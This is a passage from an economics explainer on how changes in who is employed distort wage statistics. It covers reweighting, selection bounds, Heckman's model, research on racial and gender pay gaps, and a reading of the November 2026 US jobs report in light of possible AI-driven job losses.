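The unadjusted mean for the remaining 80 people is $1,050, a rise of 9.4 percent. With the weights, the 20 people without degrees count as 32 and the 60 graduates count as 48. The weighted mean is still $960, which is correct because nobody got a raise.

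Now suppose that half the people without degrees earned $500 and half earned $700, rather than all earning $600, for reasons the survey doesn't record. If the 20 who lost their jobs were the ones on $500, the 20 who remain all earn $700. The unadjusted mean rises to $1,075 and the reweighted mean rises to $1,000, a gain of 4.2 percent, although nobody got a raise. Reweighting counts each $700 worker twice to make up for the missing $500 workers, because the two groups look identical in the data. If the 20 on $700 had left instead, the reweighted mean would have fallen to $920. A measure that followed the same people would have shown no change in either case.

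Pay commonly differs between people who look alike in the data. Daly and Hobijn (2016), in *Composition, Selection, and Aggregate Real Wage Growth*, found that people moving from unemployment into full-time work earned about 12.5 percent less than people moving the other way had earned, and that the gap was wider in recessions. Almost all of the gap was between people with similar recorded traits. A reweighted average therefore still includes much of the usual drag from low-paid joiners, so it could still rise if hiring slowed.

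Reweighting also becomes unreliable when a group nearly disappears. If 38 of the 40 people without degrees had lost their jobs, each of the two left would count as more than 12 people, and an ordinary raise for one of them could move the whole average. If all 40 had lost their jobs, there would be nobody to reweight. That could happen to the youngest workers in an occupation where firms had stopped hiring beginners.

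Researchers must also decide which traits to hold constant. European Central Bank economists Kouvavas, Kuik and colleagues (2019) adjusted average euro area wages for age, education, gender and nationality in *The effects of changes in the composition of employment on euro area wage growth*. They found that changes in the makeup of the workforce pushed wage growth up early in the financial crisis, when young and less-skilled workers lost their jobs, and pulled it down once those workers started to return. Holding only the mix of industries constant made very little difference. Holding occupation constant, like using the fixed weights of the Employment Cost Index, risks hiding the pay cuts of people whom AI has pushed into worse-paid occupations.

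Reweighting makes only a small difference to the Atlanta Fed's tracker, which already follows individuals. In March 2026 the standard version showed wage growth of 3.9 percent. A version reweighted to match the current mix of employees showed 4.1 percent, according to FRED's *3-Month Moving Average of Weighted Median Hourly Wage Growth* (2026).

### How much composition hides in a recession

Economists disagree about how large composition effects usually are. The dispute began because real wages hardly seem to fall during recessions in national statistics, although most economic models predict that they should. Solon, Barsky and Parker (1992), in *Measuring the Cyclicality of Real Wages*, argued that real wages do fall substantially, but that the fall is hard to see because the statistics give low-skilled workers less weight in recessions than in booms.

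They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same families year after year, to follow individuals' pay from the late 1960s to 1987. The effect is easy to see in 1975, when the unemployment rate rose from 5.6 percent to 8.5 percent. In data that accompany the published version (1994), average real wage growth among people in the panel fell from 2.0 percent to −0.7 percent, while growth in the national average wage rose from −0.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

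Over the whole period, each one-point rise in the unemployment rate went with 1.16 points less growth in individuals' pay but only 0.60 points less growth in average hourly earnings. Solon and colleagues attributed the 0.56-point difference to changes in the composition of the workforce, which on that estimate hide about half of the true fall in wage growth.

Cline and colleagues find a similar difference in newer data but explain it differently. They used the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which also follows people who move house, for 1984 to 2022. They measured the state of the economy by the unemployment gap, the unemployment rate minus the rate the Congressional Budget Office considers normal. Each extra point on the gap went with 0.599 points less growth in the average worker's pay and 0.364 points less growth in average hourly earnings. They attribute 95 percent of the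 0.235-point difference to the weight that average hourly earnings give to each person's raise, and 5 percent to composition.

Their argument rests on an exact formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

growth in average hourly earnings = Σ (sᵢ × wᵢ ÷ W) × gᵢ + (W* ÷ W − 1)

The sum covers everyone who works at both dates. W is average hourly earnings at the first date, wᵢ is worker i's wage at that date, gᵢ is the worker's percentage raise, and sᵢ is the worker's share of all hours at the second date. W* is what average hourly earnings would be at the second date if continuing workers still earned their old wages. The first term measures raises, and the second, the composition term, measures changes in who works and for how many hours.

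The formula multiplies each raise by the worker's old wage, so raises for well-paid people count for more. Suppose two people work the same hours, one for $20 an hour and the other for $60. In a good year the first gets a 10 percent raise and the second gets nothing. The average raise is 5 percent, but average hourly earnings rise from $40 to $41, or 2.5 percent. In a recession neither gets a raise. The average raise falls by 5 percentage points, while growth in average hourly earnings falls by only 2.5 points, even though the same two people work throughout.

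Actual pay behaves much the same way. Cline and colleagues found that when the unemployment gap was one percentage point higher, pay grew 1.2 points less for the lowest-earning quarter of workers, but only 0.1 points less for the highest-earning quarter.

The two studies disagree mainly because they used different methods. Solon and colleagues inferred the composition effect by estimating how raises responded to unemployment, separately for men and women, and attributing the rest of the gap to composition. Because they gave every raise equal weight within each sex, the remainder also included any effect of weighting by earnings. When Cline and colleagues applied this method to their own data, the estimated composition effect rose from 0.012 points to 0.235, the entire gap.

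The choice of economic indicator matters almost as much. Solon and colleagues used the change in the unemployment rate, which shows how fast conditions are getting worse, while the unemployment gap shows how bad they already are. In Cline and colleagues' analysis, composition accounts for 5 percent of the difference between the two wage measures when they use the level of the gap, and 103 percent when they use the change in the gap. They prefer the level because it still predicts wage growth when they include both indicators, and the change does not. But the composition term does respond to the change, so composition matters most when unemployment is moving quickly.

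Fast changes in unemployment were also more common in the period that Solon and colleagues studied. From the mid-1980s until the pandemic, unemployment was mostly steadier, with the 2008 financial crisis the main exception. A smaller technical difference is that earlier researchers approximated raises with logarithms, which understates large raises.

The criticism of the older method is convincing, but the 95 percent figure is less precise than it looks. The composition estimate of 0.012 has a standard error of 0.069, so the data are also consistent with an effect of about 0.15, more than half of the gap. An earlier version, *Heterogeneity and the Effects of Aggregation on Wage Growth* (Rich and Tracy, 2022), covered 1990 to 2015 and attributed 79 percent of the gap to weighting.

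Daly and Hobijn agree with Solon and colleagues, and find that composition supported wages more in the Great Recession than in the two recessions before it. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Daly and Hobijn measure full-time pay, so they count someone whose hours fall to part-time as a leaver. Average hourly earnings still include that person, but with less weight. Composition could therefore have a large effect on full-time pay and a small one on average hourly earnings.

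Both sides agree that composition matters in severe downturns. In Cline and colleagues' data, the composition term lowers growth in average hourly earnings by about one percentage point a year on average, but raises it in severe recessions. They warn against taking their results as a reason to ignore composition, and cite the start of the pandemic, when its effect was very strong.

If AI eliminated many low-paid jobs within a few months, average hourly earnings would probably mislead as they did in 2020. If the job losses were spread over many years, weighting by earnings could be the bigger problem. Slower raises for young and low-paid people who kept their jobs would hardly affect average hourly earnings. The Employment Cost Index has a similar weakness, since a 5 percent raise for the engineers earning $60 adds three times as much to it as a 5 percent raise for the clerks earning $20.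 The Atlanta Fed's tracker counts every raise equally, so it would be more likely to show the slowdown.

### Which measure to use

| Measure | What it holds constant | What it misses | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment Cost Index | Mix of industries and occupations | Changes in who does each job; moves into worse-paid occupations | Checking whether shifts between kinds of job are moving average hourly earnings |
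| Atlanta Fed's tracker | People | Anyone without a wage in both years; people who moved house; many top earners | Finding the typical raise among people who have kept working |
| Job-stayer pay in payroll records | People and their employer | Everyone who changed employer or stopped working | Seeing whether employers are freezing or cutting pay |
| Reweighted mean or median | Mix of recorded traits | Pay differences between people with the same recorded traits | Correcting for shifts in age or education when a survey doesn't follow individuals |

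All these measures describe only the pay of people who have jobs. A graduate who has never found work has no earlier wage to compare, so neither the tracker nor a job-stayer series can include them. Reweighting can make the remaining young workers count for more, but it still uses only the wages of those who were hired.

In the first version of the reweighting example, 20 of 100 people lose their jobs and nobody else's pay changes. The tracker and job-stayer pay would both show zero growth, as the reweighted mean does. That is correct for the 80 people still working, and it removes the false 9.4 percent gain. But the total weekly pay of the original 100 has fallen 12.5 percent, from $96,000 to $84,000, and all three measures would also have shown zero if the 20 had kept their jobs.

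## Estimating pay for people who are no longer working

When 20 of 100 people lose their jobs and the other 80 earn what they did before, measures that follow the same workers show no change. To include the 20, a researcher has to assign each of them a figure. This can be their current earnings, which are zero, or what an employer would pay them if they worked, which economists call a wage offer. Actual earnings are recorded, but they combine the effects of low pay and lack of work. Wage offers show whether employers value people's work less than before, but nobody observes them for people without jobs.

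Wage data cover only people who work, and they differ from people who don't. Economists call this selection. Selection is positive if workers could earn more than non-workers could, and negative if they could earn less.

### The imputed median

An imputed median wage covers both workers and non-workers. Researchers use a stated assumption to place each non-worker above or below the median. This requires less information than a mean, which would need an exact wage for each non-worker.

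Among the nine workers, median pay rose 6.9 percent, from $800 to $855, when the two lowest-paid lost their jobs and the other seven took a 5 percent pay cut. Those seven now earn $570, $665, $760, $855, $950, $1,140 and $1,425. If the two who lost their jobs are added back at the bottom, the median for all nine is $760, whether each of them is counted as earning $450, $100 or nothing. This imputed median is 5 percent below the original $800, which matches the pay cut that the remaining workers took.

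Several researchers have assumed that all non-workers would earn less than the median. Blau, Kahn and colleagues (2021) say in *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force* that this may be reasonable for men but less so for women. In earlier work, Blau and Kahn assumed that non-workers with a lot of education and experience would earn more than the median.

The result also depends on which non-workers are included. Including every adult would put retirees and full-time students below the median, which would then tend to fall as the population aged. Blau and colleagues include only people aged 25 to 54, most of whom have finished their education and not yet retired. The same age limit in a study of AI would leave out many of the beginners employers may have stopped hiring.

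### When nobody knows where the missing people belong

Suppose the two highest-paid of the nine leave instead, and nobody's pay changes. The seven who remain earn between $400 and $1,000, with a median of $700. Placing the leavers below the middle gives an imputed median of $600, and placing them above gives $800. If employers would still pay them $1,200 and $1,500, the correct median is $800, and the usual assumption that leavers belong below the middle produces a false 25 percent fall in pay. Without evidence about the leavers, we can say only that the median is between $600 and $800.

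Economists call the ends of such a range bounds, and the econometrician Charles Manski developed much of the theory behind them. If m is the share of people without a wage, the median for everyone lies between two points in the distribution of workers' wages:

lower bound: the wage that a share (0.5 − m) ÷ (1 − m) of workers earn less than

upper bound: the wage that a share 0.5 ÷ (1 − m) of workers earn less than

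If one person in six has no wage, the median for the whole group, including what those people would earn if they worked, lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the observed wages. In Gould and Kandra's hourly pay figures for 2019, the upper bound would be 37 percent above the lower one. If half the people or more have no wage, there are no bounds on the median because the missing wages could fill the middle of the distribution.

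Changes in median pay are harder to estimate than levels, because the median is known only within a range at each date. If pay is missing for one person in six at each date and workers' pay stays the same, the change in the median could be anywhere from a 27 percent fall to a 37 percent rise.

The method can still be useful when few people are missing. The table below applies it roughly to median weekly earnings, counting the year's fall in full-time employees as the missing people. As in the earlier calculation for slow job losses, it assumes that pay near the middle rises by 1.6 percent for each percentage point up the distribution.

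| Second quarter | Fall in full-time employees over the year | Published growth in the median | Growth with the missing placed below | Growth with the missing placed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11.1% | 10.4% | About 0% | About 22% |
| 2026 | 0.5% | 4.6% | About 4.2% | About 5.0% |

The range for 2020 is too wide to be much help without the evidence that low-paid workers lost most of the jobs, which points towards the lower end. For 2026, where the missing people belong in the pay distribution hardly matters, because the fall in full-time employment can account for only about 0.4 points of the 4.6 percent. But the calculation adds back only the net loss of workers. If a low-paid worker leaves and a high-paid one joins, the headcount stays the same and the median can still rise.

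Blundell, Gosling and colleagues (2007), in *Changes in the Distribution of Male and Female Wages*, applied bounds to wages in the United Kingdom. The worst-case bounds, which allow everyone who isn't working to fall either above or below a given wage, were informative for some purposes. But employment rates were often too low for these bounds to show how pay gaps between men and women, or between education groups, had changed, so the researchers added assumptions to narrow the range.

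One such assumption is positive selection at every wage: the share of non-workers who would earn less than that wage is at least as large as the share of workers who do. The median for everyone then cannot be higher than the median for workers. In the example with the pay cut, this narrows the range from $760–$950 to $760–$855. The old median of $800 is still in that range, so the assumption doesn't prove that pay fell. In the example where the two highest-paid workers leave, the assumption is false, and using it would cap the median at $700 and rule out the correct answer.

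Using restrictions of this kind, Blundell and colleagues found that wage inequality had increased within education groups and that women's wages had risen relative to men's. Both findings depend on the added assumptions being right, but these are weaker than the assumptions needed to produce a single estimate.

### Using past wages and similar workers

Researchers can often fill in a missing wage from another year if a survey follows the same people over time. Blau and colleagues used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which Solon and colleagues had used to study recessions. They started with people who worked full time and had worked at least 26 weeks in the previous year. Depending on the year, this group included 74 to 86 percent of men but only 43 to 60 percent of women. They then added part-timers and people who had worked for less of the year, and finally people who had reported a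 wage in an interview one or two years earlier or later. This raised coverage above 92 percent for men and 81 percent for women in every year they studied.

The people added at each step had lower median pay than those already in the sample. For example, among men in 2015, the part-time and short-year workers had a median of about $14 an hour in 2010 prices, compared with about $23 for the original group. This is direct evidence that selection into steady full-time work is positive, at least on average.

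Blau and colleagues used traits such as education, work experience, region and race to estimate the chance that each person who still had no wage would fall into each tenth of the wage distribution. They then entered each person ten times, once in each tenth, and weighted the entries by those chances. A simpler version uses only two groups, below and above the median. If 70 percent of workers with the same traits as a non-worker earn less than the median, the non-worker counts as 0.7 of a person below the median and 0.3 above it.

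Like reweighting, this approach assumes that people who look alike in the data would earn similar wages. Blau and colleagues tested this assumption on people with weaker ties to work whose wages were known. In almost every case, their model placed too many of these people above the median, so people without steady work tend to earn less than their recorded traits suggest. Correcting for an error of that size barely changed their estimates of the gender pay gap, but it could matter more for estimates of pay levels.

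Old wages raise a different problem when technology has changed what a person's skills are worth. In the example where the workers on $1,200 and $1,500 leave, their last wages put them above the median of $800, which is right if other employers would pay them the same. But suppose AI now does their old work, and the best offer either could get is $500. The median offer among the nine people is then $600, and a researcher who used their old wages would miss the fall from $800 to $600. Blau and colleagues acknowledge that the last wage of someone dismissed from a well-paid job may overstate what they could earn now.

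### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate non-workers' wage offers from the pattern of who works. His 1979 model has two parts:

wage offer = xβ + u

a person works if zγ + v > 0

The list x contains the traits that affect pay, such as education and experience. The list z contains the same traits plus at least one thing that affects whether a person works but not what employers would pay. The weights on x and z are β and γ, and u and v are influences the data do not record. If u and v are correlated, people who work for unrecorded reasons also tend to have unusually high or low wage offers, so estimating everyone's offers from workers' wages gives biased results.

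If u and v follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions), the average wage of workers with given traits is

xβ + cλ

The number c gives the direction and strength of selection. λ, the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the probability of working. It is 0 if everyone with those traits works, about 0.2 if 90 percent do and about 0.8 if half do. Researchers first use data on workers and non-workers to estimate each person's probability of working, and calculate λ from it. They then add λ to the wage equation as if it were another trait. Subtracting cλ from the predicted wage leaves xβ, the average offer for everyone with those traits, whether they work or not.

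Suppose two groups of women have the same education and experience. In the group without young children, 90 percent work, and the workers earn an average of $21 an hour. In the group with young children, 50 percent work, and the workers earn an average of $24. If having children does not affect wage offers, the average offer is the same in both groups, and the $3 difference comes entirely from selection. λ is about 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, so c is about $3 divided by 0.6, or $5. The average offer is therefore about $21 minus 0.2 × $5, or $20.

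The weak point is the assumption that children affect whether people work but not the wages they are offered, which economists call an exclusion restriction. If employers offer mothers less, the two groups do not have the same average offer and the $20 figure is wrong. Without any excluded variable, the correction depends entirely on the assumed bell curve. Blau and colleagues, who tried the model with young children as the excluded variable, warn that its results can be sensitive to small changes in specification.

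A suitable variable for AI displacement would be hard to find. An occupation's AI exposure, a score for how much of its work AI systems could do or are used for, might predict who loses a job. But the same technology could also lower the wages employers offer in that occupation. Exposure would then affect both work and pay, which the model does not allow.

### The Black–white wage gap

Economists studying pay gaps between Black and white Americans have argued for decades over workers missing from pay data. Their research offers perhaps the closest parallel to a slow loss of low-paid work. The median earnings of Black men rose relative to those of white men from the mid-1960s, soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination. Over the same years, Black men were leaving the labor force faster than white men. The ratio of Black to white men's participation rates fell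 from 1 in 1965 to 0.91 in 1975, according to *The Government's Impact on the Labor Market Status of Black Americans* (Butler and Heckman, 1977).

If employers had simply become more willing to hire Black workers, participation should have risen along with pay. Butler and Heckman suggested that more generous welfare programs had led low-paid workers to leave the labor force. This could raise Black workers' measured relative wages in two ways. Employers might pay more because fewer Black workers were available, which would be a real gain for those still working. Measured wages would also rise through a composition effect, because the lowest-paid workers had dropped out of the data.

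Butler and Heckman found a sign of the composition effect in two earlier studies. Finis Welch had kept non-working Black men in his 1967 data and found that the gains went mainly to younger workers. Smith and Welch later dropped non-workers from their 1970 data and found larger gains among older workers. Butler and Heckman argued that leaving out the non-workers had created these extra gains. They had weaker evidence that welfare payments led the men to stop working, because it came from at most 27 annual observations, but the composition argument holds whatever made the men stop.

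Butler and Heckman did not attribute all of the convergence to departures. Heckman later reviewed newer research in *The Impact of Government on the Economic Status of Black Americans* and concluded that selection accounted for no more than 10 to 12 percent of the measured wage growth of Black men.

In *Divergent Paths*, Bayer and Charles (2018) returned to the question with data for 1940 to 2014 from the census and the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that has taken over part of the census's role. They included all men aged 25 to 54, as Chandra and others had done, and kept those with no earnings in the calculation. Unlike the household survey, their data cover people in prison. They measured annual earnings, which depend on both a man's rate of pay and how much he works.

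Between 1960 and 2010, the share of men without a job rose from 18 to 37.8 percent among Black men and from 7.9 to 18.6 percent among white men. The table shows the median Black man's earnings as a percentage of the median white man's, converted from Bayer and Charles's age-adjusted estimates.

| Measure, all men including non-workers | 1940 | 1970 | 2005–2007 | 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual earnings | 37% | 59% | 57% | 50% |
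| Earnings per week worked | 44% | 63% | 61% | 55% |

By 2014 the gap in annual earnings was as wide as it had been in 1950, but among men with earnings it had changed little since 1970. A researcher who looked only at workers would have concluded that progress had stalled and missed that it had reversed.

This result describes what men earned without any assumption about non-workers, because their earnings were zero. Bayer and Charles note that it also describes earning potential if non-workers would have earned less than the median. That assumption is stronger for Black men than for white men, because a larger share of them were not working. If the men without jobs in 2010 had also had no earnings all year, placing them below the median would put the median Black man at about the 20th percentile of Black workers and the median white man at about the 39th percentile of white workers. The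 corrected gap compares those two men. If many of the non-working Black men could have earned more than the median, the gap in earning potential would be smaller than the gap in earnings.

Imprisonment makes the figures harder to interpret as a measure of what employers would pay, because a man in prison has no earnings even if demand for his skills has not fallen. Bayer and Charles estimate that imprisonment accounted for 43 percent of the growth in the racial gap in employment between 1960 and 2010. The table also shows that most of the widening since 1970 came after 2007, so the study is better evidence of severe and lasting damage from the Great Recession than of a steady decline over four decades.

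That also helps reconcile the study with Heckman's low estimate. He reviewed research on wage growth up to the early 1980s, before much of the rise in non-work, whereas Bayer and Charles measured earnings, which fall to zero when a man stops working. Selection can explain little of the earlier wage growth and still hide a large loss of earnings later.

Two other results bear on how AI displacement might show up. Unemployment accounted for only 22 percent of the growth in the racial employment gap. The rest came from men who were in institutions or were neither working nor looking for work. Almost all of the growth since 1970 came from changes that hurt low-earning men of any race, and Black men lost more because a larger share of them had low earnings to begin with. A technology that reduced demand for low-paid work could widen the gap between groups in the same way, even if employers treated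 workers of all races the same.

Comparing two groups' wages can mislead even when their employment rates are similar. Neal (2002), in *The Measured Black-White Wage Gap Among Women is Too Small*, used wages and sources of income from other years to estimate what non-working young women could have earned in 1990. Among employed women, Black women's median pay was 10 to 16 percent lower than white women's, depending on the survey. With non-workers included, the gap in potential pay was about 22 percent. The economist Vroman, in an update of Neal's work, points out that the two groups had quite similar employment rates. The correction therefore came mostly from differences between the Black and white women who were not working.

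### When people enter work

People joining the workforce can distort a comparison as much as people leaving it. Suppose four women could earn $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a week, and only the first two work. Their median pay is $500. If the woman who could earn $1,000 takes a job, the median rises to $600, even though employers offer each woman the same pay as before.

In *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages Over Time*, Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008) argued that changes in which women worked explained most of the apparent narrowing of the US gender pay gap between the 1970s and the 1990s. Using Heckman's model, they estimated that selection into full-time, year-round work among women had gone from negative to positive. In an earlier version, they concluded that the median working woman had caught up with the median man in earning power, but the median woman had not. In a Brown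 University announcement (2008), Rubinstein attributed the growing equality to the entry of the most able women into the workforce, not to better pay.

They checked the result with a method called identification at infinity, which uses only people who are almost certain to work. Selection can cause little bias in such a group because hardly anyone's wage is missing. But Blau and colleagues point out that 98 percent of the women in that group had an advanced degree and 76 percent had never married. The pay gap had closed more slowly at the top of the wage distribution than in the middle, so these women were not representative of women in general.

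Blau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Among steady full-time workers, women's median wage went from about 38 percent below men's in 1981 to about 16 percent below in 2015. With non-workers included, it went from about 46 percent below to about 21 percent below, so the gap was wider in both years but narrowed more over the period.

The two studies cover different years. Blau and colleagues find that selection slightly exaggerated women's progress in the 1980s, but the effect is much too small to support Mulligan and Rubinstein's conclusion. The newer estimates are also more convincing because they use actual wages for most people and correct for both men and women who are missing from the wage data. As Blau and colleagues added more actual wages, the results of the different correction methods grew closer.

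Wages from other years are less useful for estimating the pay of young people who have never had a job. If a graduate found a first job two years late, the wage from that job could be used to correct the earlier statistics, but only after those two years had passed.

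## Reading unemployment, participation and payroll figures

Job counts come out every month and can include people who have never earned a wage. On December 4, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published November figures that seemed to contradict each other. Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. Average hourly earnings rose 3.0 percent over the year to $38.10, while prices rose about 3.7 percent.

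### Where the fall in unemployment came from

The Bureau's household survey gives these levels, in thousands of people:

| | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 | Change in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian population aged 16 and over | 274,633 | 275,682 | 275,799 | +117 |
| Employed | 163,760 | 163,615 | 163,637 | +22 |
| Unemployed | 7,781 | 7,068 | 6,868 | −200 |
| Labor force | 171,541 | 170,683 | 170,505 | −178 |
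| Outside the labor force | 103,092 | 104,999 | 105,294 | +295 |

Unemployment fell by 200,000, but employment rose by only 22,000, so the labor force shrank by 178,000. Before rounding, the unemployment rate fell from 4.141 to 4.028 percent. If the labor force had stayed the same size and the extra 178,000 people had been unemployed, the rate would have been 4.128 percent. The smaller labor force therefore accounts for 89 percent of the 0.113-point fall.

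Even that calculation is a little generous to November, because the population grew by 117,000. The three household ratios are linked:

unemployment rate = 1 − (employment-to-population ratio ÷ participation rate)

The employment-to-population ratio fell from 59.35 to 59.33 percent. If participation had stayed at its October level of 61.91 percent, that drop would have raised the unemployment rate slightly, to 4.17 percent. Measured this way, lower participation accounts for the entire fall in the unemployment rate.

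These are net changes, so they don't show that 178,000 jobseekers gave up. The table would look the same if 200,000 unemployed people had found jobs and 178,000 employed people had retired. The figures on how long people have been unemployed are also evidence against large numbers giving up. The number out of work for less than five weeks fell by 253,000, more than total unemployment fell, so the main change seems to have been that fewer people had just started looking.

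### The missing million

The published fall in the labor force of just over a million over the year to November, which Rainey and others reported, is probably wrong. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, traces it to how the BLS updates its population estimates. The BLS scales the household survey to match the Census Bureau's population estimate. Each January it switches to a new estimate but doesn't revise the earlier months. If the new estimate implies fewer workers, the labor force appears to drop in January even if nobody has left it.

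The Bureau also publishes an experimental series that applies the new estimates to earlier months. In that series the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year, a difference of almost 1.4 million people from the reported loss. That is still a sharp slowdown from the year before, when the labor force grew by more than a million. Berger warns that the next Census estimates could show that the labor force shrank.

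The payroll survey avoids this problem because it counts jobs at employers. It shows an average gain of 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October, or about 800,000 in total, whereas the published household figures show employment falling by 123,000 in the year to November. Anyone comparing household levels across a January should use the experimental series or start the comparison in January. The unemployment rate is affected less because new population estimates change its numerator and denominator together.

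### Too few workers or too few jobs

Some economists think that job growth is slow because there are few additional workers to hire. In Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs* (2026), Dana Peterson of the Conference Board, a business research group, pointed to retiring baby boomers, slower immigration and deportations. *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, projects that between 340,000 and 890,000 more people will leave the United States than arrive in 2026. Gooding's *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that arrivals fell from about 4.7 million in 2024 to 2.6 million in 2025.

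With fewer people joining the labor force, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The number needed each month is roughly:

(1 − unemployment rate) × monthly growth in the labor force

If the adult population grows by 117,000 a month and 61.8 percent of them participate, the labor force grows by about 72,000, and employment must rise by 69,000 to keep the unemployment rate steady. If aging also lowers the participation rate by 0.2 percentage points a year, that removes about 46,000 people from the labor force each month, and employment must rise by only 25,000. Berger likewise puts the requirement in the low or middle tens of thousands. With a requirement that low, occasional monthly job losses are normal, as are occasional gains of over 100,000.

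Other economists see weak demand for workers. Gould wrote that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons. She told Marketplace that people had given up looking for work or were not entering the labor force, perhaps because they saw no opportunities. Rainey quotes Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who described a "low hire, low fire" economy, in which employers keep their staff but hire few new people.

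The same payroll figure can be read as weak or adequate. Payrolls grew by an average of 47,000 a month from September to November. Gould cites this as a sign of weakness, but Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research told Xinhua that, with net immigration near zero, most estimates imply that this growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

The payroll count therefore cannot settle the question, and neither can the overall participation rate, which falls in both accounts. Other figures should move differently:

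| Figure | If workers are scarce | If weak hiring discourages people | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio, ages 25–54 | Steady or rising | Falling | 80.7%, unchanged in the month |
| People outside the labor force who want a job | Steady or falling | Rising | 5.5 million, down 547,000 |
| Discouraged workers | Steady or falling | Rising | 328,000, down 120,000 |
| People working part time who want full-time work | Falling | Rising | 4.5 million, down 384,000 |
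| Average hourly earnings after inflation | Rising | Flat or falling | Down about 0.7% over the year |

Retirement hardly affects the employment-to-population ratio for ages 25 to 54. Lower immigration also has little direct effect on it, since a worker who never arrives is counted in neither employment nor the population. Employ America's *Labor market recap November 2025* (2025) reports a ratio of 80.6 percent, 0.6 points above the 2019 average, and it has hardly changed since. Widespread discouragement among people of working age would have lowered it.

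People who stop looking for work but still want a job should also add to the number outside the labor force who say they want one. That number fell by 547,000 in November, while the total outside the labor force rose by 295,000, so the whole increase was among people who said they did not want a job. This is fairly strong evidence against mass discouragement that month, although people's answers depend on what they think is possible. Someone who cannot find childcare may no longer say she wants a job. Jasmine Tucker of the National Women's Law Center told Marketplace that more than a quarter of a million women had left the labor force since January, and that the loss of immigrant childcare workers was one cause. If so, lower immigration would be shrinking the labor force both directly and by making childcare harder to find.

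Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) treated the 8 percent fall in involuntary part-time work as a promising sign. One month's fall in this series is weak evidence. The number fell by 414,000 in August, rose in September, rose by 339,000 in October and fell by 384,000 in November, which left it slightly above its August level.

Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, also quoted by Rainey, believes that the economy is at or very near full employment. Pay is the main evidence against this view, because employers competing for scarce workers would be expected to offer raises that at least kept up with prices. Inflation can outpace raises for a while even when workers are hard to find, so the pay figures do not rule out his view, but they fit it badly.

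Two other alarming figures can be explained by a fall in the number of recent jobseekers. The median unemployed person in November had been looking for 12.2 weeks, the longest in five years, and 28.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger points out that nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less. With fewer recent jobseekers, the median duration rises even if nobody takes longer to find work. Between October and November, the long-term unemployed became a larger share of the total even though their number fell by about 40,000. The median wage was misleading in 2020 for much the same reason.

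For the economy as a whole, most of these figures fit a shortage of workers better than a wave of discouragement. They are much less informative about new graduates, most of whom are under 25 and so missing from the ratio for ages 25 to 54. A better measure would be the share of each graduating class with a job a year later, compared with earlier classes. It would need to show people in further study separately, because some choose another degree and others enroll because nobody will hire them. The headline unemployment rate for people with degrees, which fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent in the year to November, is no substitute because it covers everyone with a degree aged 25 and over.

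### How much one month can show

Sampling error alone could produce November's odd combination. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' standard, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 for payrolls, and about 650,000 for household employment, to be statistically significant. Payrolls fell short of the forecast by 92,000 and household employment rose by 22,000, both below those thresholds. For the labor force, a Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) table for November 2025 gave a threshold of 879,000. That was for the shortest comparison in the table, apparently two months because the government shutdown had prevented any survey in October. A one-month threshold would be lower, but a fall of 178,000 would still be well below it.

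Revisions add to the uncertainty in the payroll figures. The Bureau revises each month twice to include late reports from employers and recalculate the seasonal adjustment. It first put the September 2026 gain at 29,000, then at 60,000 and finally at 3,000. It also cut October's gain from 165,000 to 144,000. Together, the latest revisions to those two months removed 78,000 jobs, thirteen times the loss reported for November. A month earlier, revisions to August and September had added 84,000. The Bureau will also revise November's figure twice, which could easily turn the small loss into a small gain. Once a year, it also adjusts the whole series to match unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs.

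When fewer people answer the household survey, its margins of error widen. People who have lost their jobs may also be less likely to answer, as Gould and Kandra suspected in 2020.

Averaging over several months reduces the noise. Berger calculates that over the six months to November, payrolls grew by an average of 58,000 a month and the unemployment rate fell by 0.27 percentage points. He concludes that the job market is slowly improving. Averaging does not help when the surveys put people in the wrong category, or in one that doesn't indicate whether AI affected them.

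### Where AI displacement drops out of the figures

The payroll change is the number of people who start jobs minus the number who leave them. Suppose 20 of a company's employees quit or retire each month, and it normally hires 20 replacements. If it uses AI to do some of the work and hires only 10, its payroll shrinks by 10 a month without any layoffs. The Bureau's separate Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey counts hires, quits and layoffs by industry, but not by occupation or age, so it can show that hiring in an industry has slowed but not whether companies are hiring fewer beginners or fewer experienced workers.

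The people a hiring freeze would affect first include new entrants to the labor force, who appear in no count of layoffs, and people returning to it after a break. These two groups made up 44 percent of the unemployed in October 2026. That is about 3.1 million people, almost as many as had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

Unemployment rates by occupation can miss a fall in graduate hiring, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their most recent job, not the one they want. Suppose that 1,000 people work as programmers and 40 former programmers are unemployed, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8 percent. Employers then stop recruiting graduates, and 60 people who would have become programmers are looking for work. The rate stays at 3.8 percent, though it would be 9.1 percent if the survey counted them as programmers. Graduates who worked as cashiers during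 college count as unemployed cashiers, and those who have never had a job aren't assigned an occupation.

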